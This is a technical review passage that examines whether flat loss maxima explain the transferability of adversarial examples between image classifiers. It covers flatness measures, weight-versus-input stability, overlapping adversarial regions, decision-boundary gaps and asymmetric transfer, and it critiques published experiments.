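- **Worst loss change:** the largest fall in loss within the radius, max [L(x′) − L(x′ + v)] over all shifts v with ‖v‖ ≤ r. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Deceptive Flatness*, call this zeroth-order flatness, and Qin and colleagues' attack tries to keep the worst nearby loss high.
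- **Gradient norm:** the steepest slope within the radius, max ‖∇L(x′ + v)‖ over the same shifts. Ge, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Boosting Adversarial Transferability by Achieving Flat Local Maxima*, use this measure. Zhang and colleagues multiply it by r and call it first-order flatness.
- **Hessian curvature:** the size of the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian at a point. *Why Does Little Robustness Help?* (2023) uses it to define the smoothness of a whole model over a set of data, but one can also compute it at a single adversarial example. The surface curves downwards at an interior maximum, so the eigenvalues there are negative or zero and only their size matters.

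In the worked example all three agree:

| Measure on the source | Spike, u ≈ 1 | Hill, u = 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest fall in loss within 0.2 | 0.80 | 0.015 |
| Steepest slope within 0.2 | 6.2 | 0.15 |
| Size of the curvature at the top | 50 | 0.75 |

These measures of flatness can disagree. The first two depend on the radius, and even the spike falls by only 0.0025 within 0.01 of its top. Zhang and colleagues use the term "deceptive flatness" for a small level area with steep ground close by, which an attack can wrongly treat as a properly flat region. Curvature at a single point may not reflect the steep ground at all. Ge and colleagues chose a large neighbourhood, with each pixel varying by up to 48/255, three times their perturbation limit.

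The gradient and Hessian measures also disagree at the edge of the ball. When an attack on a tilted plane stops at a corner, the gradient there may be large, so the point counts as sharp by the gradient measure, but the Hessian is zero. For attacks that end on the edge, the gradient measure may therefore partly reflect ordinary slope rather than a spike.

It is also unsafe to compare raw values between source models, because doubling all of a network's output scores leaves every prediction unchanged but changes the probabilities, and hence the loss, its gradient and its curvature. One network's loss surface may look sharper than another's only because the network is more confident.

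Qiu, Duan and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability Through Neighborhood Conditional Sampling*, combine height and flatness in one score, the average loss in the neighbourhood minus a multiple of the loss's standard deviation. They prove that the objectives of Qin and colleagues and of Ge and colleagues are special cases of their own under certain conditions. This helps in designing attacks, but all of these quantities describe only the source model and include nothing about the target.

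### The analogy with training

The expectation that flat maxima transfer better came from a comparison with training, which *Nesterov Accelerated Gradient and Scale Invariance for Adversarial Attacks* (Lin, Song and colleagues, 2019) makes explicit. Training adjusts a network's weights on training data, and testing measures how well those weights perform on new data. An attack similarly adjusts an image on the source model before the image is tested on other models. The adversarial image therefore corresponds to the trained weights, the source model to the training data, and the target model to the test data. Transfer corresponds to generalisation, which means good performance on data the network has not seen.

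Many experiments had linked flat minima over weights to good generalisation. Ge and colleagues therefore assumed that, of two adversarial examples for the same photograph, the one with the smaller maximum gradient nearby would usually transfer better.

In this analogy, attacking several source models at once corresponds to training on more data, and it does improve transfer. Lin and colleagues found that attacking one source model on several darker copies of the image at once can substitute for the extra models and takes less compute. This works because multiplying all the pixel values by a factor between 0.1 and 1.3 changes a network's average loss only slightly.

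The analogy is much weaker as evidence about flatness. Attacking one source model corresponds to training on a single data point, and nobody would expect that to generalise well. Training and test images also normally come from the same distribution, whereas researchers choose source and target models, such as a ResNet and a vision transformer, because they are well known, rather than sampling them from a population of models.

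Even in training, flatness alone does not explain generalisation. *Relative Flatness and Generalization* (Petzka, Kamp and colleagues, 2020) derives conditions under which it does. The training data must represent the test data well, and the correct label must stay roughly constant around each data point. The natural counterpart for transfer would be that the target models are close to the source model in a way that preserves an attack's effect, but whether they are is the question in dispute.

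Zhang and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that concrete evidence for the connection was lacking, and offered some by testing examples from Inception-v3 on seven other models. The examples succeeded more often on models where the correct label's loss was higher. But a high loss for the correct label is nearly the same as an error, so we would expect this result whatever the shape of the loss surface.

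### From a shifted input to a different network

A flat example is stable when the input changes a little, but flatness can explain transfer only if the example is also stable when the model changes. For the first layer of a network, the two kinds of stability are linked exactly by a special case of an identity that Petzka and colleagues use.

A first layer multiplies the input x by a table of weights W. If the input shifts by v, one can get the same result by leaving the input alone and changing the weights:

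W(x + v) = (W + D)x, where D = W v xᵀ/‖x‖²

Here xᵀ is x written as a row, so D is a table of the same size as W. Multiplying D by x gives Wv, which is exactly the effect of the shift. The later layers therefore receive the same numbers as they do when the input is shifted, and the loss is the same. The change is also small if the shift is small, because its size relative to W is at most ‖v‖/‖x‖.

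The earlier two-pixel source model has weights (2, −1) and gives the image (0.5, 0.6) a score of 0.4. Shifting the image by (−0.1, 0.1) lowers the score to 0.1. Keeping the original image but changing the weights to about (1.754, −1.295) also lowers it to 0.1. So an adversarial example that stays adversarial under every input shift up to some radius also stays adversarial under the first-layer changes that correspond to those shifts.

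These weight changes are very specific, though. They affect only the first layer, and because D depends on x, the same shift in another image corresponds to different weights. In a convolutional network, the first layer applies the same small filters everywhere in the image, but an arbitrary shift would usually require different filters in different places, so the altered layer would no longer be a convolution.

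Other small weight changes can change a network's output even where the loss is perfectly flat over inputs. For example, a network with one input and two hidden units that cancel out might compute f(x) = 100(w₁x − w₂x), with both weights equal to 1. The output is 0 for every x, so shifting the input has no effect. Raising w₁ by 1% changes the output to x. *Generalisation in fully-connected neural networks for time series forecasting* (2019) describes stability to input noise as equivalent to noise resistance in the first-layer weights, but this network is stable only to input noise.

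The general inequality runs in the opposite direction from the one the explanation needs. Ma and Ying (2021), in *On Linear Stability of SGD and Input-Smoothness of Neural Networks*, showed that for a network's output f

‖∇ₓf‖ ≤ (‖W‖/‖x‖) · ‖∇_W f‖

where ∇ₓ is the gradient over inputs and ∇_W the gradient over first-layer weights. If the output is insensitive to the weights, it must be fairly insensitive to the input, provided that W is not too large and x not too small. A small input gradient, however, puts no limit on the weight gradient.

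Cicek and Soatto (2018), in *Input and Weight Space Smoothing for Semi-supervised Learning*, found the same gap in trained networks. On a toy dataset with two-dimensional inputs, they trained three networks with 1,000, 2,500 and 10,000 units per hidden layer. The decision boundaries coincided and the outputs were almost identical, so all three were equally smooth over inputs. They then changed the weights step by step to raise the loss, and the wider networks withstood more steps.

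A separately trained network's weights differ from the source's by more than a small change. Even in the two-pixel example, the target's weights are (1, 1), and their difference from the source's weights has a length of 2.24, the same as the length of the source's weight vector. The weight change that imitated the input shift had a length of only 0.38.

Distance between weights also doesn't reliably show how differently two networks behave. Swapping two hidden units, along with all their connections, changes the weights but not the output. So does doubling the weights into a hidden unit and halving those out of it, if the unit is a ReLU, which passes on positive values and replaces negative ones with zero. Two networks that differ only in these ways may have very different weights, but every adversarial example would transfer between them, however sharp its peak. *Symmetry-quotient Flatness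 and Generalization* (Miyagawa, 2026) measures flatness in a way that ignores such changes, and shows that flatness measured this way still limits sensitivity to the input.

Stability under random weight changes is no substitute either. *Do We Really Need Permutations?* (2025) reports that in wide networks, moving the weights in a random direction harms performance less than moving them towards the weights of a separately trained network. A random change of fixed length is spread over so many weights that each one barely moves.

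The weights of models with different architectures, such as a ResNet and a vision transformer, don't correspond one to one, so no change to the weights turns one into the other. One can only compare their losses as functions of the image. Flatness would help an example transfer only if the target's loss T resembled the source's loss S after a small shift of the input, T(x) ≈ S(x + v), with roughly the same v throughout the region around the example. The target's loss at the example could then be lower than the source's by at most about the largest drop in S within a distance ‖v‖ of the example.

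This condition is hard to meet. No shift can align the two-pixel classifiers, because shifting a tilted plane doesn't change the direction of its tilt. The ImageNet networks that Liu and colleagues compared had nearly perpendicular gradients at the same photographs. If one network's surface were a slightly shifted copy of another's, and smooth over the distance of the shift, the gradients would point in nearly the same direction. So either the surfaces are so rough that a tiny shift turns the gradient by almost 90 degrees, or they are not slightly shifted copies.

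## Do examples that fail to transfer sit at sharper maxima?

If sharp maxima stop adversarial examples from transferring, the examples that fail should sit at sharper points of the source model's loss than the examples that succeed. Most published experiments measure either an example's sharpness or its success on other models, but not both. The closest evidence, from plots of a few images and averages over whole attacks, links flatness with transfer but doesn't show that the failed examples sit at sharper points than the successful ones. Experiments with many adversarial examples per image suggest that transfer depends more on the image than on the point where the attack stops.

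### Measuring a surface with 150,528 dimensions

A two-dimensional slice, like the one where Liu and colleagues found the hole, plots the loss on a plane through the image. The plane covers two of 150,528 directions, so the plot depends heavily on which two the researcher picks. If the loss forms a ridge, a slice across it looks like a sharp peak and a slice along it looks like a plateau.

Many researchers plot the loss along random directions, which can hide a peak altogether. Suppose the loss falls by 50t² at distance t in one direction and stays level in every direction perpendicular to it. A random direction is almost perpendicular to the steep one, so the loss along it typically falls by only about 0.0003t², which is too little to see on a plot.

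Averaging over random neighbours has the same weakness. *Boosting the Local Invariance for Better Adversarial Transferability* (2025) uses 20 neighbours per example and lets each pixel vary by up to 32/255. For a 224 by 224 image with pixel values from 0 to 1, such a neighbour is about 28 units from the example, but typically only 0.07 away along any one chosen direction.

The gradient norm doesn't have this problem, because the gradient always points in the steepest direction. But the norm describes only a single point. It can be the same on the side of a narrow spike as on a long, even slope, and it is zero at the top of a smooth spike.

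The full Hessian has about 23 billion entries, but a program can find its largest eigenvalue by repeatedly multiplying the matrix by a vector, without writing the matrix out. In many networks, however, the Hessian can't be used to detect a peak at all. ResNet-50 is built from ReLU units, so its output scores are piecewise linear in the input. Walter, Adilova and colleagues (2025) point out in *When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness* that ReLU has no curvature almost everywhere, so all the curvature comes from the final step, which turns scores into a loss. The cross-entropy loss never curves downwards as a function of the scores. Within each linear piece, the loss over inputs is therefore straight or curves upwards, and a peak can exist only where pieces meet.

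In a classifier with two labels, let the margin m be the correct label's score minus the wrong label's, so that the loss is log(1 + exp(−m)). Two ReLU units are enough to compute the margin m = −1 + 5|u|, where u is the input. The loss then has a sharp peak of 1.31 at u = 0 and falls to 0.69 by u = 0.2. Just beside the peak, though, the curvature is +4.9, so the loss is convex on each side. The slope there has magnitude 3.7, whereas near the top of a smooth peak it would be almost zero. Transformers differ from this ReLU network because their attention layers add curvature of their own.

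### Ma and colleagues' model alignment

The best-known pictures of an example that fails to transfer come from Ma and colleagues. They altered source models to make attacks on them transfer better, and compared the loss surfaces before and after.

They started with a trained source model and a second, separately trained network, which they called the witness. They kept the witness's weights fixed and trained the source for one more pass through its original training data, this time to reproduce the witness's probabilities for all the labels rather than to predict the correct label. To do this, they minimised the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they move apart.

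Ma and colleagues then attacked the source with 20 steps of PGD, with a perturbation limit of 4/255, and tested the examples on other networks. For each pair of networks, they used 1,000 ImageNet photographs that both networks classified correctly and for which direct attacks fooled both. The table gives the share of examples that fooled the target when the source was a ResNet-50.

| Target | Original source | Aligned with ResNet-18 | Aligned with ViT-B |
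|---|---|---|---|
| Another ResNet-50 | 61.5% | 88.1% | 42.1% |
| DenseNet-121 | 50.6% | 78.5% | 37.8% |
| VGG-19 | 43.5% | 67.9% | 33.4% |
| Inception-v3 | 36.1% | 55.2% | 27.6% |
| Swin | 22.7% | 32.3% | 18.5% |
| ViT-B | 18.9% | 20.5% | 17.7% |

Alignment with a small convolutional network greatly improved transfer to other convolutional networks, but alignment with a transformer made transfer worse. A ViT-B source gained even more from alignment with the smaller ViT-T, which raised its success against a ViT-T target from 36.4% to 88.2%.

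In a separate test, examples computed on the aligned ResNet-50 alone transferred better to all ten targets than examples computed on the original ResNet-50 and ResNet-18 together, so the gain doesn't come simply from using two networks instead of one.

Ma and colleagues looked for an image on which the adversarial example made with the original source model failed against the target, but the one made with the aligned source model succeeded. They then plotted slices of the loss surface, each passing through the clean image and spanning the attack's perturbation and a random direction at right angles to it. The failed example appeared to sit at a sharp maximum of the original source's loss, yet it barely raised the target's loss. The aligned source's loss surface was much flatter around the successful example. They saw this with both ResNet-50 and ViT-B.

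The plots illustrate the explanation well, but they can't test it. Ma and colleagues chose an image on which one example failed and the other succeeded, which fixed in advance how the target would respond to each. That choice didn't fix the sharp peak on the original source, but the plots don't show whether that peak is unusual, because they include no example from that source that transferred. If the examples that transferred sit on equally sharp peaks, sharpness doesn't explain the failure.

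The sharp and flat points also belong to different networks, and alignment changed other things besides the smoothness of the surface. The average cosine between the gradients of ResNet-50 and its ResNet-18 witness rose from 0.043 to 0.096. The examples may have transferred better because the source had become more like other convolutional networks. The poor results with a transformer as witness support this explanation. Training on any network's probabilities probably smooths the surface somewhat, and if training on the transformer's did, smoothness wasn't enough for good transfer.

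### What kind of point did the attack reach?

Ma and colleagues also averaged the gradient norm and the largest eigenvalue over 1,000 random test images. This avoids relying on a hand-picked image, but the averages mix examples that transfer with examples that don't.

| ResNet-50 | Clean images | Images with random noise | Attacked images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm, original | 0.056 | 0.057 | 0.453 |
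| Gradient norm, aligned | 0.032 | 0.032 | 0.171 |
| Largest eigenvalue, original | 4.16 | 4.34 | 0.10 |
| Largest eigenvalue, aligned | 1.25 | 1.27 | 0.05 |

At a smooth maximum inside the ball, the gradient would be zero. Here it is eight times larger after the attack than before, so most of the examples probably lie on the edge of the ball. A pixel reaches the limit after four steps of 1/255 in the same direction, and the attack took 20 steps.

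The attack may instead have been oscillating around the tip of a tent-shaped maximum, or the loss may still have been rising when the attack stopped. The stopping test from the first section would distinguish these two cases, where its value is positive, from a maximum on the edge of the ball, where its value is zero.

The eigenvalues aren't evidence of sharp peaks either, since the curvature at attacked images is about a fortieth of that at clean ones. The attacked images are the sharpest points in the table by gradient norm but the flattest by curvature, so a researcher could use them to argue for either sharpness or flatness.

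### How confidence distorts the measures

The two measures disagree because both depend on how confident the network is, and they respond to confidence in opposite ways. Suppose someone multiplies all of a two-label classifier's scores by a constant k. The loss becomes log(1 + exp(−km)). Where the margin is linear and changes by 1 per unit of distance, the gradient norm is k(1 − p) and the curvature is k²p(1 − p), where p is the probability of the correct label. For an adversarial example at m = −1:

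| | k = 1 | k = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | 1.31 | 10.0 |
| Gradient norm | 0.73 | 10.0 |
| Curvature | 0.197 | 0.0045 |

Raising k changes no prediction. An attack that uses only the sign of the gradient would also return the same example, so how well that example transfers couldn't change. Yet the gradient norm has grown almost 14-fold, and the curvature has shrunk by a factor of more than 40.

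Ma and colleagues note that training the aligned networks on another network's probabilities keeps them from becoming overconfident. That alone would lower the gradient at attacked images. It can't be the full explanation, because reducing k should increase the curvature at images that a network gets confidently wrong, but the measured curvature halved. Alignment probably also made the scores themselves vary more slowly.

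Comparing examples on a single source model holds k fixed, but the margin still differs between examples. With k = 1, an example just past the decision boundary, at m = −0.1, has a gradient norm of 0.52 and a curvature of 0.249. An example further past it, at m = −3, has a gradient norm of 0.95 and a curvature of 0.045, so it is sharper by gradient norm but flatter by curvature. The second example may be more likely to transfer because it would still be on the wrong side if the target model's boundary were a little further out. A researcher could therefore find that sharp examples fail to transfer when measuring curvature, but that they succeed when measuring gradient norm, even if the loss surface has no peaks.

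Walter and colleagues observed the same rise and fall in a trained network. They measured sharpness after each step of a ten-step PGD attack on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, with a perturbation limit of 8/255. Sharpness peaked as the images crossed the decision boundary, then dropped almost to zero while the loss kept rising. The attack ended in broad, flat regions, which they named the "Uncanny Valley", where the network misclassified the images with high confidence.

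They measured sharpness over the weights of the last layer and didn't test transfer. But their formula includes the sum of p(1 − p) over all the labels, and in a ReLU network the same factor limits the curvature over inputs. This sum is large when the network spreads probability over several labels and close to zero when it gives nearly all the probability to one label, whether or not that label is correct. An example that has barely crossed the boundary will therefore tend to look sharp when sharpness is measured by curvature, even if it lies on a slope rather than at a maximum.

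Measures based on the change in loss have a related fault. *Boosting the Local Invariance for Better Adversarial Transferability* acknowledges that its own measure isn't normalised, so attacks that reach a higher loss look sharper. It therefore compares each attack only with an improved version of the same attack.

### Correlations between attacks and between models

Flatness and transfer rise together when researchers compare whole attacks. Qiu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Boosting Adversarial Transferability with Low-Cost Optimization via Maximin Expected Flatness*, ran nine attacks on 100 images, with ResNet-50 and then Inception-v3 as the source. They sampled 100 points near each example, computed the average change in loss per unit of distance, and averaged the results for each attack. The rank correlation with the transfer rate was −0.90 on ResNet-50 and −0.87 on Inception-v3, where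 −1 would mean the flatter attack always transferred better. For a second measure, the standard deviation of the nearby losses, they reported −0.92 and −1, but the values in their table give about −0.88 and −0.95.

These correlations are strong, but each is based on nine data points, one per attack. Attacks differ in many ways besides flatness, such as whether they use momentum or average the gradient over several points, and those features could improve transfer independently of flatness. In one exception, on ResNet-50, Qin and colleagues' attack reached points about five times flatter than a momentum attack that adjusts each gradient using nearby points, yet it transferred less often (79.6% against 83.9%). Attacks that reach flatter points could also transfer better on average even if, within every attack, the sharp examples transferred just as well as the flat ones.

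Plots in papers on new attacks have the same limitation. For instance, Zhang and colleagues plotted the loss around examples for four random images to compare one attack with another, but they did not compare examples that transferred with examples that failed to transfer.

*Query-Free Adversarial Transfer via Undertrained Surrogates* (2020) compares source models rather than individual examples. It fits a linear regression that predicts the target's accuracy under attack from gradient similarity and curvature, with a separate constant for each source architecture. Both predictors were highly significant (p < 0.001), which suggests that curvature matters even after controlling for gradient similarity. But the measurements describe whole models, so they don't show which of a model's examples were sharp.

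### A hundred perturbations for each image

Katzir and Elovici (2021), in *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?*, trained 101 VGG-19 networks on the same CIFAR-10 training data, so that only the random starting weights differed. They used one network as the source and the other 100 as targets. They computed 100 different adversarial examples for each of 100 images, 10,000 in all, and recorded the share of the targets that each example fooled.

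An example fooled 36% of the targets on average, and 23% of the targets gave the same wrong label as the source. The share of targets fooled varied far more between images than among examples for the same image. Its standard deviation averaged 0.19 among the 100 examples for a single image and was 0.45 across all 10,000 examples, so the choice of image accounts for up to 82% of the variance.

An earlier MNIST experiment by Katzir and Elovici gave an even more lopsided result. It used 1,000 images, again with 100 examples per image, and small convolutional networks that differed only in their starting weights. The standard deviation was 0.02 within an image and 0.18 overall, and the average example fooled 8% of the targets.

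Adversarial examples made from the same image tend to transfer about equally well, which is some evidence against the idea that transfer depends on which maximum the attack reaches. If some maxima around an image were shared between networks and others were specific to one network, some of the image's examples should fool most targets and others hardly any. A simpler explanation is that some images lie close to every network's decision boundary, so almost any change that fools one network will fool the rest.

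However, the experiment doesn't refute the local-maximum explanation. Perhaps some images have only sharp peaks around them and others only broad ones, in which case sharpness would also vary mainly between images. Katzir and Elovici didn't measure sharpness. Their examples also weren't at maxima, because their attack, a version of HopSkipJump, moves along the source model's decision boundary and stops very close to it rather than climbing the loss.

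For some CIFAR-10 images, the 100 examples made from the same image varied widely in success, and Katzir and Elovici concluded that different perturbations of one image can fool different sets of targets.

Whether an example transfers also depends on the particular source network. When the attack was repeated with identical settings on a second source that differed only in its starting weights, the outcome was the same for 80% of the examples. Much of that agreement came from examples that fooled no target, and excluding them lowered it to 27%. So two networks with the same design and data can have quite different local geometry, as the local-maximum explanation requires, though the difference here is in their decision boundaries.

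Sharpness on the source also can't explain why an example works on one kind of target and not on another, because it is the same for every target. Katzir and Elovici tried their MNIST examples on 100 random forests, which classify by a vote among many decision trees. The average example fooled 74% of the forests, and the correlation between an example's success on forests and on networks was only 0.24. Given that correlation, no single score could correlate above about 0.79 with both success on forests and success on networks.

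Levy, Amit and colleagues (2022), in *Ranking the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, used PGD, an attack that does climb the loss. They ran it 27 times on each image, with random starting points, step sizes and numbers of steps, and tried to pick the example most likely to transfer. They scored each example by running it through three other networks and averaging the probability that each network gave to incorrect labels.

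Choosing the best of the 27 examples for a given image improved transfer only modestly, while choosing the best images helped much more. On ImageNet, 35.5% of all the examples transferred from ResNet-18 to DenseNet-121, compared with 99.0% of the top-scoring 5%. This fits Katzir and Elovici's result, this time with a gradient attack. However, the 27 runs don't isolate the effect of the end point, because some took too few small steps to change any pixel by more than about 1/255, while others could reach the full limit of 4/255.

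Levy and colleagues also tried scores that need only the source model, including its uncertainty about the clean image and how much random noise changed its confidence, a crude measure of flatness. These gave a useful ranking for only 45 of 100 combinations of architectures, and then only for picking the single best image. Both scores describe the clean image, so they are identical for all 27 of its adversarial examples. A direct test would measure sharpness at each of the 27 examples, pair up those with equal loss and perturbation size, and count how often the flatter one transfers better.

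## Do different networks share the same adversarial regions?

The local-maximum explanation requires regions of error that only one network has, and several studies have measured how much two models' regions overlap. In small networks, these regions are wide and overlap a great deal, but they overlap less near their edges. An example near an edge can therefore fail to transfer even if neither network has a separate region of error that the other lacks.

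### Counting adversarial directions

In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) estimated the width of these regions by finding as many perturbations of one image as they could that fooled the source network and were all at right angles to one another. A broad region of wrong predictions has room for many such perturbations, rather than the one or two that fit in a thin spike.

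Suppose the attacker may change the image by an L2 length of up to ε, the input gradient is g, and the loss must rise by γ to cause an error. On a straight slope, a perturbation r raises the loss by g · r, and a full step along the gradient raises it by ε‖g‖. A full step in another direction is enough if the cosine of its angle with the gradient is at least

a = γ / (ε‖g‖)

By Pythagoras's theorem, the squared cosines between one vector and any set of mutually perpendicular directions add up to at most 1. If k directions each have a cosine of at least a, then ka² ≤ 1. An image with d pixel values also has at most d perpendicular directions. The largest possible number is therefore

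k = min(⌊1/a²⌋, d)

where the brackets mean rounding down. An attacker can reach this limit by tilting k perpendicular axes until they all make the same angle with the gradient. For a = 0.2 the formula gives 25 directions, each at about 78 degrees to the gradient.

Tramèr and colleagues print the ratio inverted, which would make a equal to 5 in this example, but a is a cosine and cannot exceed 1. The count grows with the square of the perturbation size and the square of the gradient norm. It decreases as the required rise in loss increases, although they write the opposite.

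The researchers did not know in advance how much the loss had to rise, so they tried several values and kept the one that gave the most successful perturbations. They used MNIST images with pixel values from 0 to 1 and perturbations of length 5. A perturbation of that length, spread evenly over the 784 pixels, changes each pixel by 0.18, which is easy to see.

| Average per image, or share of cases | Fully connected networks | Convolutional networks |
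|---|---|---|
| Directions that fooled the source | 44.28 | 15.18 |
| Directions that also fooled the target | 24.87 | 2.24 |
| Random mixtures that fooled the source | 99% | 80% |
| Random mixtures that fooled the target | 89% | 63% |
| Transfer rate of a single gradient step | 95% | 68% |

For the most vulnerable images, more than 200 directions fooled the fully connected source. Nearly all random mixtures of the successful directions (random points in the space they span) also fooled it, so the directions seem to belong to one continuous region rather than dozens of separate pockets.

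### Shared regions with private edges

For convolutional networks, only 15% of the directions transferred, but 63% of random mixtures of those directions fooled the target. These results could both occur if the two networks' adversarial regions overlap in the middle but not at the edges.

Suppose the source's decision boundary is flat and lies at a distance of 1 from the image. With perturbations of length ε = 5, the attacker needs a cosine of 1/5 with the gradient, so there are 25 perpendicular directions that fool the source. Each of these perturbations advances only 1 unit towards the boundary and just reaches it. If the target has a parallel boundary at a distance of 1.2, none of the 25 fools it, although a step of the same length straight along the gradient crosses both boundaries. The target has 17 adversarial directions, all of which would also fool the source.

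Mixing the 25 directions in equal parts gives the gradient direction itself, which advances the full 5 units. Mixing them with random weights between 0 and 1 typically advances about 4.3 units, well beyond both boundaries. The mixtures that Tramèr and colleagues tested probably had mostly positive weights too. A negative weight reverses an adversarial direction, which lowers the loss, so with many negative weights the success rate would probably have been below the 99% they reported.

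Counting the directions that transfer understates how much two networks' adversarial regions overlap. The method looks for as many directions as possible, which pushes each one towards the edge of the source network's region, where a small difference between the networks' boundaries is most likely to prevent transfer.

The counts of 44.28 and 15.18 are also not true dimensions, because clipping changed the directions of the perturbations. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) point out that Tramèr and colleagues clipped pixel values to the range from 0 to 1 before giving the images to the networks. When Paiton and colleagues checked 100 MNIST images, they found that no pair of clipped perturbations was still exactly perpendicular. The comparison between networks is more reliable, since a perturbation that fooled both networks did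 so whatever its angle to the others.

### Stopping between two boundaries

Even if two networks' adversarial regions overlap, an example may fail to transfer because it stops just past the source network's decision boundary and short of the target's. This explanation doesn't require an isolated adversarial region in either network, and the source's loss could keep rising well beyond the example.

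Tramèr and colleagues measured how far apart two models' decision boundaries are by moving away from each test input in a straight line, in steps of 0.05, until each model changed its label, then taking the difference between the two distances. They moved in three directions from each input: towards an adversarial example computed on the source model, towards the nearest test input with a different label, and towards a random input that the source model labelled differently. The models were a logistic regression, a support vector machine (another linear classifier) and a neural network, trained on MNIST or on a set of Android apps labelled as malware or harmless.

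For most pairs of models and most directions, the two models' decision boundaries were closer to each other than to the image. Along the adversarial direction of one neural network on MNIST, that network's boundary was 1.64 from the image on average, and the gap between its boundary and another network's was 0.32. The gap was 0.63 when the other network was adversarially trained.

A perturbation of length 1.7 would thus fool the average source but might not fool the target. One of length 2 would usually cross both boundaries, and one of length 2.3 would usually cross the adversarially trained network's boundary too. The perturbations in these experiments had length 5, so most should transfer. But an average gap of 0.32 could also come from a gap of 3.2 for a tenth of the images and no gap for the rest. A pocket that only the source has would produce a gap that large, so the measurements limit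 how common such pockets can be along these lines but don't rule them out.

The gaps along adversarial directions were much larger when the support vector machine was the source. Tramèr and colleagues attributed this to the different optimisation problem that its attack has to solve.

Another experiment by Tramèr and colleagues suggests that examples near the boundary fail to transfer even where the source network's loss has no bump. It used an attack that searches only the small region around an image where a ReLU network's scores are exactly linear, so the loss can peak only on the region's edge. The attack fooled a fully connected source network for 93% of test images, but only 17% of its examples transferred, compared with 95% for the gradient step. For 70% of the images, none of its perturbations transferred. Tramèr and colleagues note that the attack may find smaller perturbations than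 the gradient step does. That would explain the low transfer rate if many of its examples stopped between the source's and target's boundaries.

They also tried to use the curvature of the loss to find more adversarial directions, choosing a source network with smooth units so that its Hessian would be non-zero. The Hessian's entries were so small that the best perturbation was almost parallel to the gradient. That network's loss was therefore nearly linear around clean MNIST digits, which makes narrow bumps unlikely there.

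The 8% transfer rate that Katzir and Elovici found on MNIST also fits this account, because their attack stops very close to the source's boundary. Increasing the perturbation in the same direction would help distinguish the two explanations. An example that stopped early should start to fool the target while still fooling the source, whereas an example in a small pocket should soon stop fooling the source. The examples that Szegedy and colleagues stretched in 2013 behaved like ones that had stopped early.

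This account works best for attacks that stop early or use small perturbations. It is less convincing when an attack uses the largest perturbation allowed and drives the source's loss very high, yet still fails on the target. The target's boundary must then be much further away than the source's in that direction, and the account doesn't explain why.

### Regions that come from the data, and a task without transfer

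Two models may share an adversarial region because they learned from the same data. Tramèr and colleagues demonstrated this with a perturbation that uses no model. For the task of telling handwritten 3s from 7s, they moved each 3 a distance of 4 towards the average 7, and each 7 the same distance towards the average 3.

| Model | Accuracy on clean digits | Accuracy on shifted digits |
|---|---|---|
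| Linear | 98.2% | 39% |
| Quadratic | 99.3% | 51% |
| Fully connected network | 99.3% | 43% |
| Convolutional network | 99.9% | 76% |

No attack climbed a loss surface to produce these perturbations, so they could not have overfitted to a source model. Tramèr and colleagues also proved that such a shift will make a model misclassify some inputs if two conditions hold. The model's last layer must rely at least partly on the difference between the average features of the two labels, and the shift in pixels must move the features mainly along that difference. The quadratic model met both conditions. The convolutional network did not meet the second but still misclassified 24% of the shifted digits.

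They then built a task on which transfer fails. On the ordinary 3s and 7s, adversarial examples transferred between a linear and a quadratic model more than 60% of the time. To make the new task, they changed two pixels near the centre of each image so that the two values had opposite signs in every 3 and the same sign in every 7. Neither pixel is informative alone, because each can be positive or negative for both digits, but the sign of their product always gives the label.

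A linear model only adds up weighted pixel values, so it can't use the product of the two pixels and must rely on the shape of the digit. A quadratic model can multiply pixels, so it learns this artificial signal. Both models were still vulnerable to small changes, but to different ones. The usual gradient step fooled the linear model, and changing the signs of the two pixels fooled the quadratic model. Neither change transferred to the other model, and fooling both required combining the changes.

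The linear model's loss always rises in the same direction, so it has no local maxima. Its adversarial examples still failed to transfer, because the two models relied on different features. Two accurate and vulnerable models therefore need not share an adversarial region, though the task is artificial and doesn't show how often this happens with real photographs.

### One-way transfer

Wu and colleagues objected that similar boundaries can't fully explain transfer, because similarity is symmetric and transfer is not. In their main example, mentioned earlier, attacks succeeded 58.7% of the time from DenseNet-121 to VGG-13 and 15.9% of the time in the other direction. Their text gives the lower figure as 19.1%, but that is the result for the one-step attack. That attack was also asymmetric, succeeding 47.6% of the time from DenseNet-121 to VGG-13.

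The objection is too strong geometrically. In the example with parallel boundaries at distances of 1 and 1.2, the models have identical gradient directions. An attack that stops 0.1 past the nearer boundary fails on the other model, while one that stops 0.1 past the further boundary fools both. Transfer is therefore 0% one way and 100% the other, although the gap between the boundaries is the same in both directions. Katzir and Elovici make a related reply. They point out that an untargeted example transfers if the target's boundary separates it from the original image, which depends on the individual example rather than the overall similarity of the two models. This is correct but follows almost directly from the definition of transfer, so it doesn't predict which model will be the better source.

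A difference in distance to the decision boundary also doesn't explain the results for VGG-13. Wu and colleagues ran five steps on every source instead of stopping at the boundary. If VGG-13 had a closer boundary than DenseNet-121, VGG-13 should be the easier target for other sources too. The table gives the success rates of their iterated attack, with one source per row.

| Source | On ResNet-18 | On ResNet-101 | On VGG-13 | On DenseNet-121 |
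|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | – | 43.4% | 58.0% | 49.2% |
| ResNet-101 | 57.2% | – | 41.6% | 46.9% |
| VGG-13 | 26.8% | 10.8% | – | 15.9% |
| DenseNet-121 | 63.8% | 50.7% | 58.7% | – |

VGG-13 is about as easy to fool as DenseNet-121. ResNet-18's examples fool VGG-13 somewhat more often than they fool DenseNet-121, and ResNet-101's fool it somewhat less often. Perturbations computed on VGG-13 transfer poorly to ResNet-18, ResNet-101 and DenseNet-121, which suggests that they cause most of the asymmetry. They aren't weak in general, since they fooled the closely related VGG-16 90.7% of the time. They seem to exploit something that VGG networks share and the other three mostly lack.

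Adam, Smirnov and colleagues (2019) tested asymmetry more directly in *Reducing Adversarial Example Transferability Using Gradient Regularization*. They trained pairs of small convolutional networks on MNIST with the same architecture and starting weights, but made one network's output much more sensitive to the input. The less sensitive network always had a gradient norm of 0.1.

| Gradient norm of the sensitive network | Transfer to the sensitive network | Transfer from the sensitive network |
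|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 82.4% | 82.3% |
| 1.0 | 83.4% | 56.0% |
| 3.0 | 78.3% | 27.8% |
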